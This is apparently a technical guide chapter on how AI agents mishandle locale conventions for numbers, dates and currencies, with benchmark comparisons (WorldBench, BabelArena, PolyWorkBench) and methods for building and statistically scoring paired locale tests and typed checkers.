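A checker that reads only the new row can miss that a file mixes conventions, because the row may be correct on its own. The checker has to compare the row's notation with the rest of the column.

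### A silent error in the invoice task

Suppose the supplier in Munich bills exactly 1,234 euros, and the invoice shows the amount as 1.234 €. The ledger holds two other invoices due in April, for 8,450.00 and 612.40 euros. The ledger tool accepts text and parses it by US rules.

1. The agent opens the invoice and correctly understands that the company owes more than a thousand euros.
2. It calls the ledger tool with the text "1.234". The tool reads this as a little over one euro, rounds it to cents and stores 1.23.
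3. The tool replies that it has added the row, and the agent moves on.
4. The agent asks the ledger for the total due in April. The ledger returns 9,063.63 instead of 10,296.40.
5. The agent emails the finance manager that the company needs €9,063.63 for April's invoices.

This is a carry-over error, since the agent read the invoice correctly but passed the German notation to a tool with US rules. The mistake gets harder to spot at every step. The ledger row is wrong by a factor of 1,000, and anyone who looked at it would find a bill for €1.23 odd. The total is only 12% too low. The email contains a single plausible figure, given to the cent, with no warning that it might be wrong. If the payment tool takes its amount from the ledger, the supplier will be underpaid and may be the first to notice the error.

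An invoice for 1.234,56 € might have caused less trouble, because a strict parser would have rejected it. In the trace, the agent could have caught the mistake by reading the stored row back before it asked for the total. A locale test catches it by comparing the totals from the two runs, which differ by 1,232.77 euros (1,234 minus 1.23).

The scoring program behind every accuracy figure in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that work in Greek, had almost the same fault. It deleted commas and read the result as an English number. Greek uses a point for thousands and a comma for decimals, so the program read 114.200 as 114.2 and 3,5 as 35. On the mathematics questions, one model wrote six answers with a thousands point, and the program marked five of them wrong although they were right. Deleting the decimal comma could also make a wrong answer count as correct.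 As in the invoice task, the total still looked plausible, and the researchers found the errors only when they checked the code for another purpose.

### Locale mismatch in WorldBench

*WorldBench* has 1,600 tasks in seven languages and eight cultural settings, counting the United States and Britain separately. Each setting has 200 tasks for 50 invented people. The agent works with spreadsheets, documents, email, a calendar and a command line, and may take up to 30 steps. Each workspace also contains 15 to 20 distracting files, such as outdated copies of the file the agent needs.

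A task counts as solved only if the final state passes all of the task's checks and the agent has left every unrelated file exactly as it was. The best of the nine main models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed the checks on 59.3% of tasks and solved 49.2% by this stricter standard. EuroLLM 9B came last with 10.8%. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones. These are the percentages of tasks that the top three solved in each setting:

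| Setting | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 58.4 | 57.4 | 56.0 |
| English, United Kingdom | 56.8 | 56.9 | 55.5 |
| Spanish | 49.9 | 48.9 | 47.0 |
| Italian | 49.1 | 48.1 | 46.5 |
| French | 47.7 | 46.9 | 45.5 |
| Portuguese | 46.9 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| German | 46.2 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| Chinese | 38.6 | 38.8 | 43.5 |

To find out why agents failed, the researchers inspected 400 failed runs and sorted them into six patterns. Each figure is a percentage of the failures in its column.

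| Pattern | All | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that resembles the right one | 24.6 | 27.1 | 22.8 |
| Reading the same file repeatedly without acting | 19.1 | 21.4 | 17.5 |
| Using a shell command where a safer tool exists | 17.8 | 19.6 | 16.5 |
| Locale mismatch | 15.2 | 6.8 | 21.4 |
| Stopping too early | 13.7 | 14.9 | 12.7 |
| Sending a malformed action | 9.6 | 10.2 | 9.1 |

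Locale mismatch was the only pattern whose share varied much with language, and it peaked at 26.9% in Chinese. *WorldBench* counts a locale mismatch when an agent writes a date or number the way another country would, for example with the month first in a task set in Italy. According to the researchers, the agents understood the instruction but wrote the values in the wrong form. In one Italian task, the agent had to write a reminder letter stating the outstanding balance, 1.250,50 euros. It found the right balance but wrote it in another notation, so the check failed.

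The other five patterns keep nearly the same proportions to one another in both columns, as one would expect if agents working in languages other than English made the usual mistakes at the usual rate and locale mismatches in addition.

The overall figure of 15.2% depends on which failures the researchers inspected. It matches the other two columns only if about 42% of the inspected runs were in English, although English accounts for two of the eight settings. If a quarter of the runs had been in English, the overall figure would have been about 18%. The separate figures for English and other languages don't depend on the share of English runs. The Chinese figure is less certain, because it may be based on only about ten runs. If the researchers divided the other 230 or so runs evenly among six settings, each had about 38.

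The results also don't show how often agents misread their inputs. None of the six patterns covers a value that is simply wrong, such as a misread price or an error in arithmetic, so it is unclear how the researchers classified such runs.

Some mismatches were also less harmful than others. In a French task, an employee drove 112 km at 0.38 euros per kilometre, and the agent had to email the amount to the treasurer. The check requires the text "42,56", so an agent that writes 42.56 fails even though the treasurer would probably understand it. But if the amount were one thousand two hundred and fifty euros and the agent wrote 1,250, she could read it as 1.25.

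*WorldBench* can't directly show the effect of changing only the locale, because its tasks were written separately for each setting and are not matched pairs. The researchers balanced the topics, applications, types of check and solution lengths, but German tasks may still be harder in ways that this balancing missed. They warn against reading the gaps between settings as the effect of language alone. The inspected failures are less affected, since a person can recognise an American date in an Italian letter without comparing it with an English version.

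### Language-related errors in BabelArena

*BabelArena* does use matched tasks, presenting each of 699 tasks from four existing agent benchmarks in 23 languages. The tasks include ordering food, planning trips, shopping and customer service. Five models with tools attempted every task three times. The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt, as a percentage, by how much training text is available in each language.

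| Model | High-resource (such as English, French) | Medium-resource (such as Thai, Turkish) | Low-resource (such as Tamil, Khmer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 43.9 | 36.8 |

Success fell by 5.7 to 9.5 points from high-resource to low-resource languages. Translation problems may explain part of this. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated another agent benchmark into ten languages and attributed 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's performance loss outside English to the agent, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the checker. In one Japanese task, the checker rejected two runs because the agent had left out the currency, but accepted a third run with the same omission. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig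 and Wuebker, 2026) adapted tasks more carefully and raised success rates by up to 32.7% over minimally translated versions. *BabelArena*'s construction includes checks for such faults, but its translations still scored lower in low-resource languages (3.91 out of 5) than in high-resource ones (4.28).

The researchers also examined 1,600 failed runs on VitaBench, the source benchmark, which covers deliveries, in-store purchases and travel. They took 20 for each combination of five models, four task types and four languages (English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil). Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, labelled each run from a list of 39 specific errors. It could assign several labels to a run, but the published shares count only the one it chose as the main cause.

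One of the 39 labels is "locale convention error". It covers the wrong format for a date, number, currency or unit, but also the wrong name order, form of address or level of politeness. It belongs to a multilingual group with four other labels:

- replying in the wrong language;
- mixing languages in one reply;
- producing garbled characters;
- misusing a tool because of language, for example by passing it a translated value.

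Together, these five labels accounted for 3–5% of each model's failures, or about 10 to 16 of its 320 inspected runs. Most of these failures involved tool misuse, so errors in dates, numbers and units must have been rarer. Tamil had the largest share of language-related errors.

Counting failures misses some effects of language, because an agent can recover. In the shopping tasks, agents searched a translated product catalogue, and in low-resource languages 54–69% of their searches returned nothing, compared with 6–17% in English. In one Telugu task, Qwen 3.8 Max first searched with English phrases. It eventually bought the same four products as in the English run, but needed 201 tool calls instead of 25. A checker that compares only final states would not detect this difference.

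Agents also slipped into English when they wrote to the user. In a review of 2,000 runs on planning and general tasks where the agent had not kept to the required language, 91.2% of the switches were to English. Some agents wrote "Let me check the weather now" before calling a tool.

### Why the figures differ

Locale mismatch accounts for 21.4% of the inspected non-English failures in *WorldBench*, while language-related errors of every kind account for 3–5% in *BabelArena*. This is probably mainly because the two benchmarks localise different things. *WorldBench* fills its files with local dates, currencies and decimal marks, and many of its checks require the agent to write in the same notation. *BabelArena* translates the text but keeps the dates and codes that its tools depend on identical in every language, so its agents had fewer chances to confuse day and month.

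The two papers also label failures differently. In *WorldBench*, researchers chose among six broad patterns, including one for locale errors. In *BabelArena*, a model labelled the failures and had many alternatives to choose from. If an agent misread 1.234 and ordered the wrong quantity, the labelling model could record the main cause as a wrong answer, a misinterpreted tool result or a locale convention error. Its instructions reserved multilingual labels, such as the locale one, for "genuine language-induced problems", which probably favoured the other two. Broad outcome errors, such as a wrong or incomplete answer, made up 46–58% of each tested model's failures, and some may have begun with a misread value.

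The denominators also differ. *BabelArena*'s range combines four languages, and a quarter of the inspected runs were in English. If none of the English runs had a language-related error, the range for the other three languages would be 4–7%. *WorldBench* also counts a run as failed when the agent changes an unrelated file, even if it completes the task correctly. Those extra failures make the share due to locale mismatch smaller than it would be among wrong results alone.

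### From a share of failures to a share of tasks

Neither figure is the chance that an agent will get a convention wrong. If an agent fails a fraction f of its tasks, and locale errors cause a fraction s of those failures, then locale errors make it fail f × s of all its tasks.

Comparing shares of failures between models can be misleading. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 non-English tasks and fails 400 of them. If 21.4% of the failures are locale mismatches, they account for 86 tasks, or 8.6% of the total. If a newer model makes half as many mistakes of every other kind but just as many locale mismatches, it fails 243 tasks, and the share of failures due to locale mismatch rises to 35%, although the number is still 86.

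The same calculation gives a rough estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro on *WorldBench*. The model failed 42.4% of the English tasks and 53.6% of the others. If locale mismatch caused the same shares of its failures as it did for all models combined, it made the model fail about 3% of the English tasks and 11.5% of the rest. That 8.6-point difference would explain about three-quarters of the gap in failure rates. This supports the researchers' view that locale mismatch is the main reason for the gap, although the estimate relies on a small sample and on tasks that are not matched.

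On VitaBench, the five models failed 58% to 70% of their attempts across all 23 languages. If the four inspected languages are typical, language-related errors caused roughly 2% to 3.5% of all attempts to fail.

Both estimates leave out locale errors in runs that passed. For example, an agent may write an American date in a German note that isn't checked, or search with an English phrase and then try again. The estimates also leave out locale errors in runs whose failure the researchers attributed to another cause. Agents therefore probably make more locale errors than these figures suggest, though not all of them make a task fail.

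### Workflows that mix languages

In both benchmarks, each task is set mainly in one language, but office work often involves several. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 67 workplace tasks in which the request, the files and the required output can each be in a different language. A task has on average 3.4 input files in 2.3 languages. For example, an agent may get a request in Korean with log files in Chinese and operating procedures in English.

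The researchers ran eight models in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partly correct work. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an average of 0.923 in the Claude Code harness, but it scored 0.698 in the Codex harness.

Li and colleagues describe two recurring problems in low-scoring languages. In comprehension errors, the agent misreads a figure or name in the source and never recovers. This is the misreading error defined above. In coordination errors, the agent understands the source, but its output drifts from it over many steps. Carry-over can cause this drift, though the researchers do not say how often conventions were involved.

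Their example of a coordination error comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.328 on German tasks in the OpenClaw harness but 0.685 in Claude Code. The model could therefore handle the German files, and seems to have lost track of them in OpenClaw. But there are only three German tasks, so failing one completely can lower the average by up to 0.33.

Commerce tasks were the hardest. On five of the 16, at least 24 of the 30 combinations of model and harness in the detailed analysis scored below 0.4. One of the five is to enter Japanese receipts in an English spreadsheet. The five tasks require currency conversion, reconciling figures over several steps or filling in a strict spreadsheet layout, and a single mistake in arithmetic or format could ruin the whole result. An error like the one in the invoice trace would also ruin it.

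Mixing languages may not be the main difficulty. The task with the most failures, which 28 of 30 combinations failed, is a pricing task with English instructions. Each task exists in only one version, so the results can't show how much better an agent would do if all the files were in one language. A metamorphic test could measure the difference by translating the Japanese receipts into English and keeping everything else the same.

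### Typed fields as a safeguard

One objection is that the tools are at fault. Suppose the ledger tool had typed fields, each accepting only one kind of value: a number for the amount, an ISO code for the currency, an ISO date and, for weights, a separate field for the unit. The agent could then never store 1.234,56 as text or leave the date order ambiguous. On this view, a locale test mostly reveals badly designed tools, and the remedy is to redesign them.

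Some evidence suggests that agents work well with a fixed interface. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer-service benchmark, includes a version of its telecoms tasks in which the customer speaks Japanese but the tool descriptions, arguments and results are in English. This mix of languages did not substantially hurt the more capable models. When Nguyen and colleagues translated everything in their customer-service tasks, agents broke a tool's declared format only 0.12 times per 100 turns.

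Caciolai and colleagues left timestamps and identifiers unchanged in every language and sorted failed runs by the first check that failed. For the three agents they examined, failures on quantitative checks, such as the number of emails retrieved, differed by less than half a percentage point between English and the other languages. The losses came from agents taking the wrong number of actions and writing poor replies. This fits the objection, but the timestamps contained no local date formats for the agents to misread.

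Typed fields can't prevent misreading, because the wrong value often has the right type.

| Field | Rejects | Still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.234,56 | 1.234 for an invoice of 1,234 euros |
| ISO date | 03.04.2027 | 2027-03-04 for 3 April |
| Currency code | $ | USD for a price in Canadian dollars |
| Unit | a weight without a unit | 20 lb for a parcel of 20 kg |

Before an agent fills in a typed number field, it has to decide whether 1.234 on the invoice means 1,234 or a little over one. Typed fields prevent carry-over of notation and mixed formats within the ledger, because every row has the same form. But they can also remove evidence of how the amount was originally written. If the ledger keeps the text "1.234 €", a person may later recognise it as German, which they couldn't do from a stored amount of 1.23.

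Converting values with software has the same weakness, because a program that mishandles the notation can spoil values that the model had right. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* describes one attempted remedy, in which small models translated a sentence and a program then replaced the dates and numbers. The average score fell from 50.3% to 26.9%, and the best model's score on numbers in German fell from 92% to 49%.

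Many existing tools also lack the information an agent needs. Developers often connect tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 randomly chosen servers and found no fatal errors in their formal definitions. But a valid definition can still describe an amount as plain text, or as a number with no currency. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined the meaning of the descriptions on 10,831 servers. On 32% of the servers, descriptions gave parameters the wrong meaning, and on 29% they did not explain what a tool returns. If such a tool returns 1.23, the agent can't tell whether the amount is in euros or thousands of euros.

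Better tools wouldn't remove the need for locale tests, because agents also have to work with material that has no typed fields. A company can redesign its own ledger, but it can't decide how a supplier writes an invoice, and a letter to a customer has to use ordinary local notation. Even the spreadsheets in *WorldBench* lack typed fields. Its tool changes a cell by writing text into it, and the French mileage table gives the rate as 0,38. A written specification doesn't guarantee correct units either. The specification for the file that misled the Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators required the correct unit, but the program that wrote the file didn't follow it.

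A tester can find out how much a better tool would help by running the same German invoice with two versions of the ledger tool, one that takes the amount as text and one that takes it as a number. If the agent fails only with the text version, typed fields would solve the problem. If it enters €1.23 in both, it has probably misread the invoice, and changing the ledger won't help.

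## Building and scoring a locale test

Comparing two versions of a ledger tool or an invoice works only if the versions are identical apart from the locale, unit or format change and the checker judges both correctly. If either condition fails, a flaw in the test looks like a mistake by the agent.

### From a task to a pair of runs

1. List every place where a quantity appears.
2. Mark each place as fixed, rewritten in another notation, or converted to another unit or currency.
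3. Store each quantity once as a canonical value and let software write it into the variant from locale data. Then read every value back and compare it with the original.
4. Check that the variant still contains a locale signal. If it doesn't, label the affected outcomes as undetermined.
5. Run a known correct solution in both versions.
6. Run the agent in both versions, several times each.

For the invoice, the first two steps could produce this list:

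| Place | Source version | German version | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice: amount | €1,234.56 | 1.234,56 € | rewritten |
| Invoice: due date | 04/03/2027 | 03.04.2027 | rewritten |
| Invoice: number | 2027.104 | 2027.104 | fixed |
| Ledger tool: example date in its description | 2027-01-31 | 2027-01-31 | fixed |
| Checker: expected amount | EUR 1234.56 | EUR 1234.56 | fixed |
| Checker: expected weight in the reply | 44.1 lb | 20 kg | converted |

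A tester shouldn't swap every comma and point in a file, because that would turn the invoice number 2027.104 into 2027,104, and the agent could no longer match the invoice with the supplier's records. The example date in the tool's description is easy to overlook, but changing it could lead the agent to send dates in a format the tool rejects.

The known correct solution in step 5 is a script that makes the right tool calls. If the script passes in the source version and fails in the German one, the environment or the checker is faulty. The script already contains the right values and never reads the invoice, so running it won't reveal a wrong date there. Step 3 therefore includes reading the values back. A second script that enters 4 March is also useful, because the checker should reject it.

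### BabelFlow as a precedent

*BabelArena* built its translated tasks with a procedure called BabelFlow, which follows a similar order. A coding agent first reads and runs the original benchmark to find all the text it uses, including text in databases, output parsers and grading code. The agent also records which pieces of text must agree. For example, a product name in the user's request has to match the name in the shop's database and in the expected answer.

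The coding agent then sorts the text into three types.

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Preserved exactly | tool names, identifiers, dates |
| Translated freely | instructions, company policies, descriptions |
| Translated once and reused everywhere | cities, products, weekdays |

In a locale test, dates in tool arguments can stay in the first group, but the tester has to rewrite dates in documents. Like product names, dates must agree wherever they appear, so the script should derive every occurrence of a date from the same canonical value. Any weekday must also match its date.

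After translation, three verifying agents based on different models perform identical actions in both versions and compare the tools' responses, the final states and the grades. People review every reported defect and send the real ones back to the step that caused them.

The researchers tested the procedure by adapting 40 tasks into Chinese in three ways. A broken reference is a name or value that no longer matches its counterpart elsewhere. A behavioural mismatch occurs when equivalent actions have different results in the two versions.

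| Method | Tasks with broken references | Tasks with behavioural mismatches | Relative token use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate each piece separately | 20.0% | 5.0% | 1.00 |
| Translate shared terms once | 7.5% | 2.5% | 1.78 |
| Complete procedure | 2.5% | 0% | 3.35 |

The number of tasks with broken references fell from eight to three and then to one. Reusing translations therefore brought most of the improvement, although one or two tasks could easily change the comparison. A test that changes only numbers and dates should cost much less than any of these methods because it doesn't need a model to translate anything.

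### Errors in adapted tasks

Careless adaptation can damage many of a benchmark's tasks. When Kim and colleagues had linguists review translated research questions from an agent benchmark, the linguists changed between 81% and 100% of the tasks, depending on the language. In one task, the translation program had turned the answer CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba, into the Arabic word for a lion cub. A German chess task had the opposite fault. Its answer key kept the English notation Rd5, although German players write Td5 because their word for rook is *Turm*.

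The corrections raised the success rates of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 by at least 10.9 points in each of the five languages. The agents had web search and other tools. A difference that large could hide the effect of a locale change or be mistaken for it.

The type of error mattered too. Gemini's result changed from wrong to right or the reverse in 67.9% of cases where the linguists had marked a mismatch between question and answer, compared with 40.6% for tasks with awkward wording. These figures don't isolate the effect of each correction, because many tasks had several faults and an agent can also change its answer between runs of an unchanged task. They still suggest that a tester with limited time should check the answer key before fixing awkward wording.

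Some of the corrections would be unsuitable for a metamorphic test. One question was about returning bottles on a road trip in the United States. The linguists moved the trip to Korea, with new roads, metric units and a local reward scheme. This makes the question more natural for a Korean user, but it changes the quantities, so the tester could no longer say how the two answers should be related.

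### One convention at a time

If an agent fails on a fully German invoice, the tester can't tell whether the number format or the date format was responsible. Changing one convention at a time shows this, but it can also create documents that hardly anyone would write. A small factorial design, which tests every combination, covers both problems. Here are the four versions for two conventions, with invented success rates:

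| Version | Amount | Invoice date | Due date | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | €1,234.56 | 03/20/2027 | 04/03/2027 | 90% |
| German numbers | 1.234,56 € | 03/20/2027 | 04/03/2027 | 78% |
| German dates | €1,234.56 | 20.03.2027 | 03.04.2027 | 80% |
| Both | 1.234,56 € | 20.03.2027 | 03.04.2027 | 86% |

Changing only the numbers lowers success by 12 points, and changing only the dates lowers it by 10. If the two effects added up, success with both changes would be 68%. The actual figure is 86%, so the interaction is 86 − 78 − 80 + 90 = 18 points. This agent handles fully German invoices fairly well and has more trouble with invoices that mix formats. Changing only one convention at a time would overestimate the problem for a company whose German invoices use German formats throughout.

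Every version needs its own locale signals. Here, the invoice date and the cents provide them. If the amount were a whole number of euros, such as 1.234 €, the second version would need another amount with cents, because the American dates would otherwise suggest that the point is a decimal mark.

Each added convention doubles the number of combinations, so five conventions make 32 versions. Changing one convention at a time requires only six versions, including the source. The tester can then add combinations that occur in real documents and those that include a convention the agent handled poorly.

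### How checkers misjudge values

Many checkers search the agent's output for an expected piece of text. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark for agents that use websites, has a "must_include" rule that gives full marks to any answer containing the expected text. If the expected amount is 234.56, an answer of 1,234.56 passes. According to *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, 176 of the benchmark's tasks use this rule, while 45 require an exact match.

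*TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, accepts a match only at word boundaries, so 10 doesn't match part of 100. This isn't enough for formatted numbers, because standard regular expressions also treat a comma or a point as a boundary, so 234 would match the end of 1,234. *TimeWarp* has a separate function for numeric answers that parses the whole number.

Deleting separators before comparing numbers can make a check accept a wrong amount. The most common check in *WorldBench*, which accounts for 41% of all its checks, looks for required text in a file. It removes thousands separators before comparing numbers, but the paper doesn't specify which character it removes in each language. If it always removes commas, then in the French mileage task, where the correct amount is 42,56 euros, it would look for 4256. An email that promised 425,60 euros would become 42560, which contains 4256, so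 the check would accept a payment ten times too large.

The table compares three ways to check that email. The last one reads a complete amount in French notation, along with its currency.

| Amount in the email | Search for "42,56" | Search after deleting commas | Read as a French amount in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42,56 EUR | pass | pass | pass |
| 42.56 EUR | fail | fail | wrong notation |
| 142,56 EUR | pass | pass | wrong value |
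| 425,60 EUR | fail | pass | wrong value |
| 42,56 USD | pass | pass | wrong currency |

Other scoring programs have similar rules. Kim and colleagues remove punctuation before comparing answers, which would make 12.34 equal to 1,234 if applied literally to numbers. The answer extractor described in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* drops zeros after a point, so it would reduce a German 3.000 to 3.

A tolerance can be too tight or too loose. If a checker requires exactly 7.456454 miles for a distance of 12 km, it will reject the sensible answer of 7.5. But a tolerance of 2% would accept a long ton in place of a metric ton, since they differ by only 1.6%. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a testing tool that treats numbers within 0.1 of each other as equal. That margin would be harmless for a delivery distance in kilometres, but it would treat exchange rates of 0.90 and 0.99 euros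 per dollar as equal, even though they differ by 10%.

The tolerance should therefore depend on the field, with none for payments and dates. For a converted distance, the tester can decide how many decimal places the reply needs and allow half a unit in the last place. With one decimal place, that is 0.05 miles, so 7.5 passes and 7.6 fails.

A language model can also act as the checker. *Surfer 2* replaced WebArena's text matching with a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges. This avoids rejecting an answer over harmless differences in wording, but the judges may misread a local number. They may also have been set up for English. Caciolai and colleagues found that their original judge had been given only English examples, so it could reject a correct message in another language. Code can check amounts and dates more reliably, leaving the model to judge qualities such as tone and completeness.

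### A typed comparison

A typed checker reads each field as a particular kind of value, such as a date or an amount of money, and under one convention. In pseudocode:

```
check(field, state, original):
    expected = field.rule(original)
    raw = state.read(field.location)

    if raw is empty:
        return "missing"
    if field.copy_exactly:
        return "pass" if raw == expected else "wrong text"

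    value = parse(raw, field.type, field.convention)
    if value is unreadable:
        return "wrong notation"
    if value.unit != expected.unit:
        return "wrong unit or currency"
    if difference(value, expected) > field.tolerance:
        return "wrong value"
    return "pass"
```

Here `original` is the trusted answer for the source run, and `field.rule` is the rule ψᵢ for that field. The tester writes trusted answers only for the source tasks, and the rules give the expected values for every variant. For the 200 tasks in 20 locales described at the beginning, the tester writes 200 sets of answers instead of 4,000.

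The parser must use only the field's own convention, or it would accept 42.56 in the French email. Trying other conventions after a failure is a good way to find the cause, but it doesn't change the verdict. If a wrong date becomes correct when the checker swaps the day and the month, the agent probably read them in the wrong order.

The checker should also distinguish its own errors from the agent's. If the test refers to a spreadsheet cell that doesn't exist, the checker should stop with an error. *TimeWarp* does this for faulty specifications, which would otherwise count as failed tasks. Without this check, a wrong cell address in only the German version of a locale test would look like a locale effect.

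### Scoring pairs of runs

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks once in the source version and once in the follow-up version, with these invented results:

| | Follow-up passes | Follow-up fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source passes | 140 | 24 |
| Source fails | 10 | 26 |

The agent passes 164 tasks in the source version and 150 in the follow-up version. Its success rate falls from 82% to 75%, a net loss of 7 points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this loss. It uses only the tasks whose result changed, because the others don't show which version is harder. If the locale made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely. With b tasks that pass only in the source version and c that pass only in the follow-up version, the statistic is

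χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 10)² / (24 + 10) = 5.76

This exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold at the 5% level. Without a locale effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 1.4 to 12.6 points, so the test provides evidence of a loss but only a rough estimate of its size.

Some of the 24 tasks may reflect ordinary variation between runs rather than locale errors, so the tester has to run the source version again to measure that variation. De Zarzà and colleagues include a control like this, an "identity" metamorphic relation that leaves the problem unchanged. Suppose that 11 tasks pass only in the first source run and 9 only in the second. Then 20 of the 200 results change with no change of locale, compared with 34 between the source and follow-up runs. Most of the 34 changes could be ordinary variation,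 though the net loss of 14 tasks probably isn't.

To find out which of the 24 tasks the locale affects, the tester can run each one again several times in each version. The first results shouldn't count in this comparison, because the tester chose these tasks for passing in the source version and failing in the other, and some of them did so by chance.

If every task has several runs, the tester must also decide what counts as success. Caciolai and colleagues ran each task three times. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between English and the other languages depended on the rule:

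| Rule | Gap |
|---|---|
| At least one of three runs passes | 9.1 points |
| Average of single runs | 14.0 points |
| All three runs pass | 17.5 points |

The first rule suits a task where someone can check the results and choose the best one. A company pays an invoice only once, so the second or third rule is more relevant to the payment agent.

If 34 of 200 tasks change result, a loss of less than 6 percentage points would not reach the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a loss half that size would take about four times as many tasks. The tasks should also vary, because 200 invoices made from one template mostly test the same thing. A tester who compares twenty locales needs a stricter threshold, because about one locale would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance. Undetermined cases should be scored separately, because the agent passes them by asking a question.

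### False alarms

Cho and colleagues judged 62% of the inspected violations to be real faults, but that figure is an average. *LLMORPH* reports that the rate of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The researchers inspected about three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that rarely failed influenced the 62% as much as one that failed often. Multiplying the 62% by the average violation rate of 18% gives 11%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of all tests that found a fault.

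Comparing free text often caused false alarms. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the program didn't recognise that two replies both meant "unknown". Classification tasks with three fixed answers didn't have this problem. Ledger fields are more like fixed answers than free text, so a locale test that compares stored values should have fewer false alarms of this kind.

Repeating a test doesn't reliably remove false alarms caused by a bad transformation. Cho and colleagues took the 99,099 tests that had broken a relation and ran them nine more times. Of these, 28% broke the relation all ten times. Among the violations that people had inspected, 21% of the real faults recurred in every run, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad transformation, since a garbled question stays garbled in every run while a model may make a real mistake only some of the time.

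Caciolai and colleagues found the same pattern with agents. They looked at tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 could solve in English but struggled with in another language. When it failed every run in that language, the cause was a translation defect in 59% of cases. When it failed only some runs, the cause was an agent error in 75% of cases. One task asked about calendar events whose titles began with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" with a word for job titles, and the agent failed all three runs in each of these languages after passing all three in English.

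If an agent fails a German variant every time, the tester should inspect the variant before blaming the agent. Reading the values back and running a correct solution will already have ruled out many defects, but neither would have caught the calendar mistake. Someone who reads German still has to check the task, because the text contained no wrong value and a scripted solution runs the same way however the question is worded.

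### Changing only the document format

The largest similar test changed the file type. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, uploaded the same records as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV to four commercial services. The services used GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long, all of which newer models have replaced. In each task, the service made a decision about one document, such as answering a medical exam question or predicting whether a customer would default on a credit card. OpenAI's service opened the files with a code tool. None of the tasks involved changing files or databases over several steps.

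The study ran 250 records from each of four data sets three times in every format and service, for a total of 48,000 runs. It checked three metamorphic relations.

| What should stay the same | Records that broke the relation |
|---|---|
| The decision | 41.3% |
| The facts cited in support of it | 25.1% |
| Whether three repeated runs agree with one another | 45.3% |

CSV files caused the most errors. On one set of healthcare records, average accuracy fell from 93.1% with plain text to 67.9% with CSV. Checking the second relation also revealed problems that comparing decisions would miss, because the decision stayed the same in 36% of the cases where the cited facts changed. An agent could similarly reach the right payment date for the wrong reason, for example by assuming that every invoice puts the day first.

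The results also show why a tester should compare the paired answers to each question. On the medical questions, Anthropic's service scored 55.4% with Markdown and 57.2% with JSON, but its decisions differed on 16.1% of the questions. The scores were close because gains on some questions largely offset losses on others.

However, the 41.3% figure overstates the effect of format. It counts any disagreement among four formats without subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs in one format, which can be large. On the healthcare records, OpenAI's service gave the same decision in all three runs for only 14% of the CSV files. Statistical tests confirmed that CSV led to more errors than plain text or Markdown, but the study doesn't show how many of the changed decisions were due to variation between runs.

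Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies on two of the data sets. Taking a majority vote over three runs reduced the share of inconsistent decisions by only 7 points on average, since a service that misreads a file will often misread it again. Converting every file to the format that had worked best reduced it by 44 points. Much of that reduction is automatic, because the service then receives the same format every time, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence that conversion helps. On the healthcare records, the accuracy of OpenAI's service rose from 69.9% with CSV files to 98.7% after conversion to Markdown. A similar remedy for invoices would be to rewrite every date in ISO form before the agent reads it, but this requires knowing in advance whether the supplier puts the day or the month first.
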